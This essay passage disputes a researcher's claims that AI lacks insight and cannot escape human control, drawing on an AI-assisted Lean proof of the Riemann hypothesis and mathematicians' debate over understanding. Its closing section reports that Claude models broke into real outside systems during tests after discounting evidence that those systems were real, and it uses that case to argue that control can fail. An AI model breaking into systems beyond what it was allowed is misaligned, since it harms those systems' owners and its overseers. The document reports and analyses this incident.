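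Taken at face value, these results refute Roitblat's prediction. Replacing multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts is a change of representation that nobody had published. Williams recalls Terence Tao saying in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

Blind search could not have found the proof, although Roitblat might answer that 17 million lines look more like the product of blind search than of insight. The length is certainly odd. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Maier says that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the proof from end to end. But the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and with only two options for each, the number of combinations would have about 246,500 digits. Lean can check each lemma separately, which makes the search far easier,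 but something still has to choose lemmas that help complete the proof.

The proof may also contain a much shorter one, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in more familiar terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. If the final version rests on a few ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere, it will be hard to deny that the proof involved insight, but Williams says it is too early to tell.

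### Problems that people had already stated

A stronger reply is that people had stated all three problems precisely. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and experts had written it in Lean before Alpöge began. The AI systems had a fixed goal and an exact test of success.

This reply doesn't justify the prediction about insight, because the mutilated chessboard is also a precisely stated problem. It is an insight problem because its statement doesn't reveal how to think about it, and the same was true of the Riemann hypothesis. The reply does support step 2 of Roitblat's argument, because people formulated the questions and the AI results show only that models can answer them.

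Many mathematicians think answers matter less than the understanding gained in finding them. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one used to reliably indicate new ideas, which mathematicians would then simplify until a student could learn them. The medallists worry that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them. They also say that, in the past, years of training produced results and also developed the ability to ask new questions.

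The Riemann proof came ten weeks later and closely fits their description, since a computer has checked it and no person understands it. Persiflage writes that a proof and its author's understanding are now "two quite different things", and ends the post by suggesting that work on the hypothesis can now begin. Others object to the medallists' standard. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too much for any one mathematician to absorb.

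The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't claim that AI can't formulate problems. In one sense AI systems can, because a long proof consists mostly of intermediate statements, each of which is a small new problem that has to be posed. Nobody gave Claude the 819,000 lemmas in its proof, for example. But the proof doesn't show whether a model can pose a question worth answering for its own sake.

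Mathematicians often find such questions while failing at something else. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

$$1,\, 8,\, 27,\, 64,\, 125 \;\to\; 7,\, 19,\, 37,\, 61 \;\to\; 12,\, 18,\, 24 \;\to\; 6,\, 6$$

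The attempt on Fermat failed, but it led him to a general rule that no one had asked him about. Repeated differences of consecutive $n$th powers eventually settle at $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$, which is 6 for cubes.

According to Anthropic, when Claude was asked to tackle the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, it failed to prove it but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper, Claude (2026), credits the argument to the model, and says that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and that two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it. This is modest evidence that a model can recognise a worthwhile result it was not looking for. But a person chose the area, and Anthropic had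 an incentive to publicise a success.

The wider evidence is mixed. Models did little better than chance at predicting experts' preferences in the TASTE comparison of research proposals. It is also too soon for the strongest kind of evidence, because the value of Riemann's question became clear over more than 150 years, and no question from an AI system has been around long enough to be judged that way. Nobody has shown that models can pose questions of lasting value. Their dependence on people's questions so far doesn't show that they are unable to, since until recently there was little reason to ask them for any.

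Mathematics is also a favourable case because a proof checker can settle whether an answer is right. Roitblat's examples of ill-structured problems have no such test. One is whether Venice should raise its buildings or install barriers against the sea. People have to decide what they are trying to protect before they can compare solutions. Success with the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of this kind of judgment. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, current models would fall short of generality because of what they can't do, rather than because humans built them.

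### Dependence and control

Roitblat also concludes that models which depend on people can't escape control. This doesn't follow, even if the rest of the argument is right. Dependence gives people control only if they can withdraw something the system still needs. Nearly everything on Roitblat's list, from the training data to the number of layers, is in place before anyone uses the model, so people can't stop the model by refusing to supply it afterwards. They can still cut off the electricity or the computers, but those are not on the list.

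A program doesn't need general intelligence to get out of its designer's control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had designed and written all of it, but it spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of machines.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

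Roitblat might take this as support for another of his claims, that the danger from AI lies in its stupidity and in people's willingness to trust it, since a more perceptive model might well have stopped. But a system that misjudges its surroundings while breaking into other people's computers is still out of control, and knowing that people designed it doesn't make it easier to stop.
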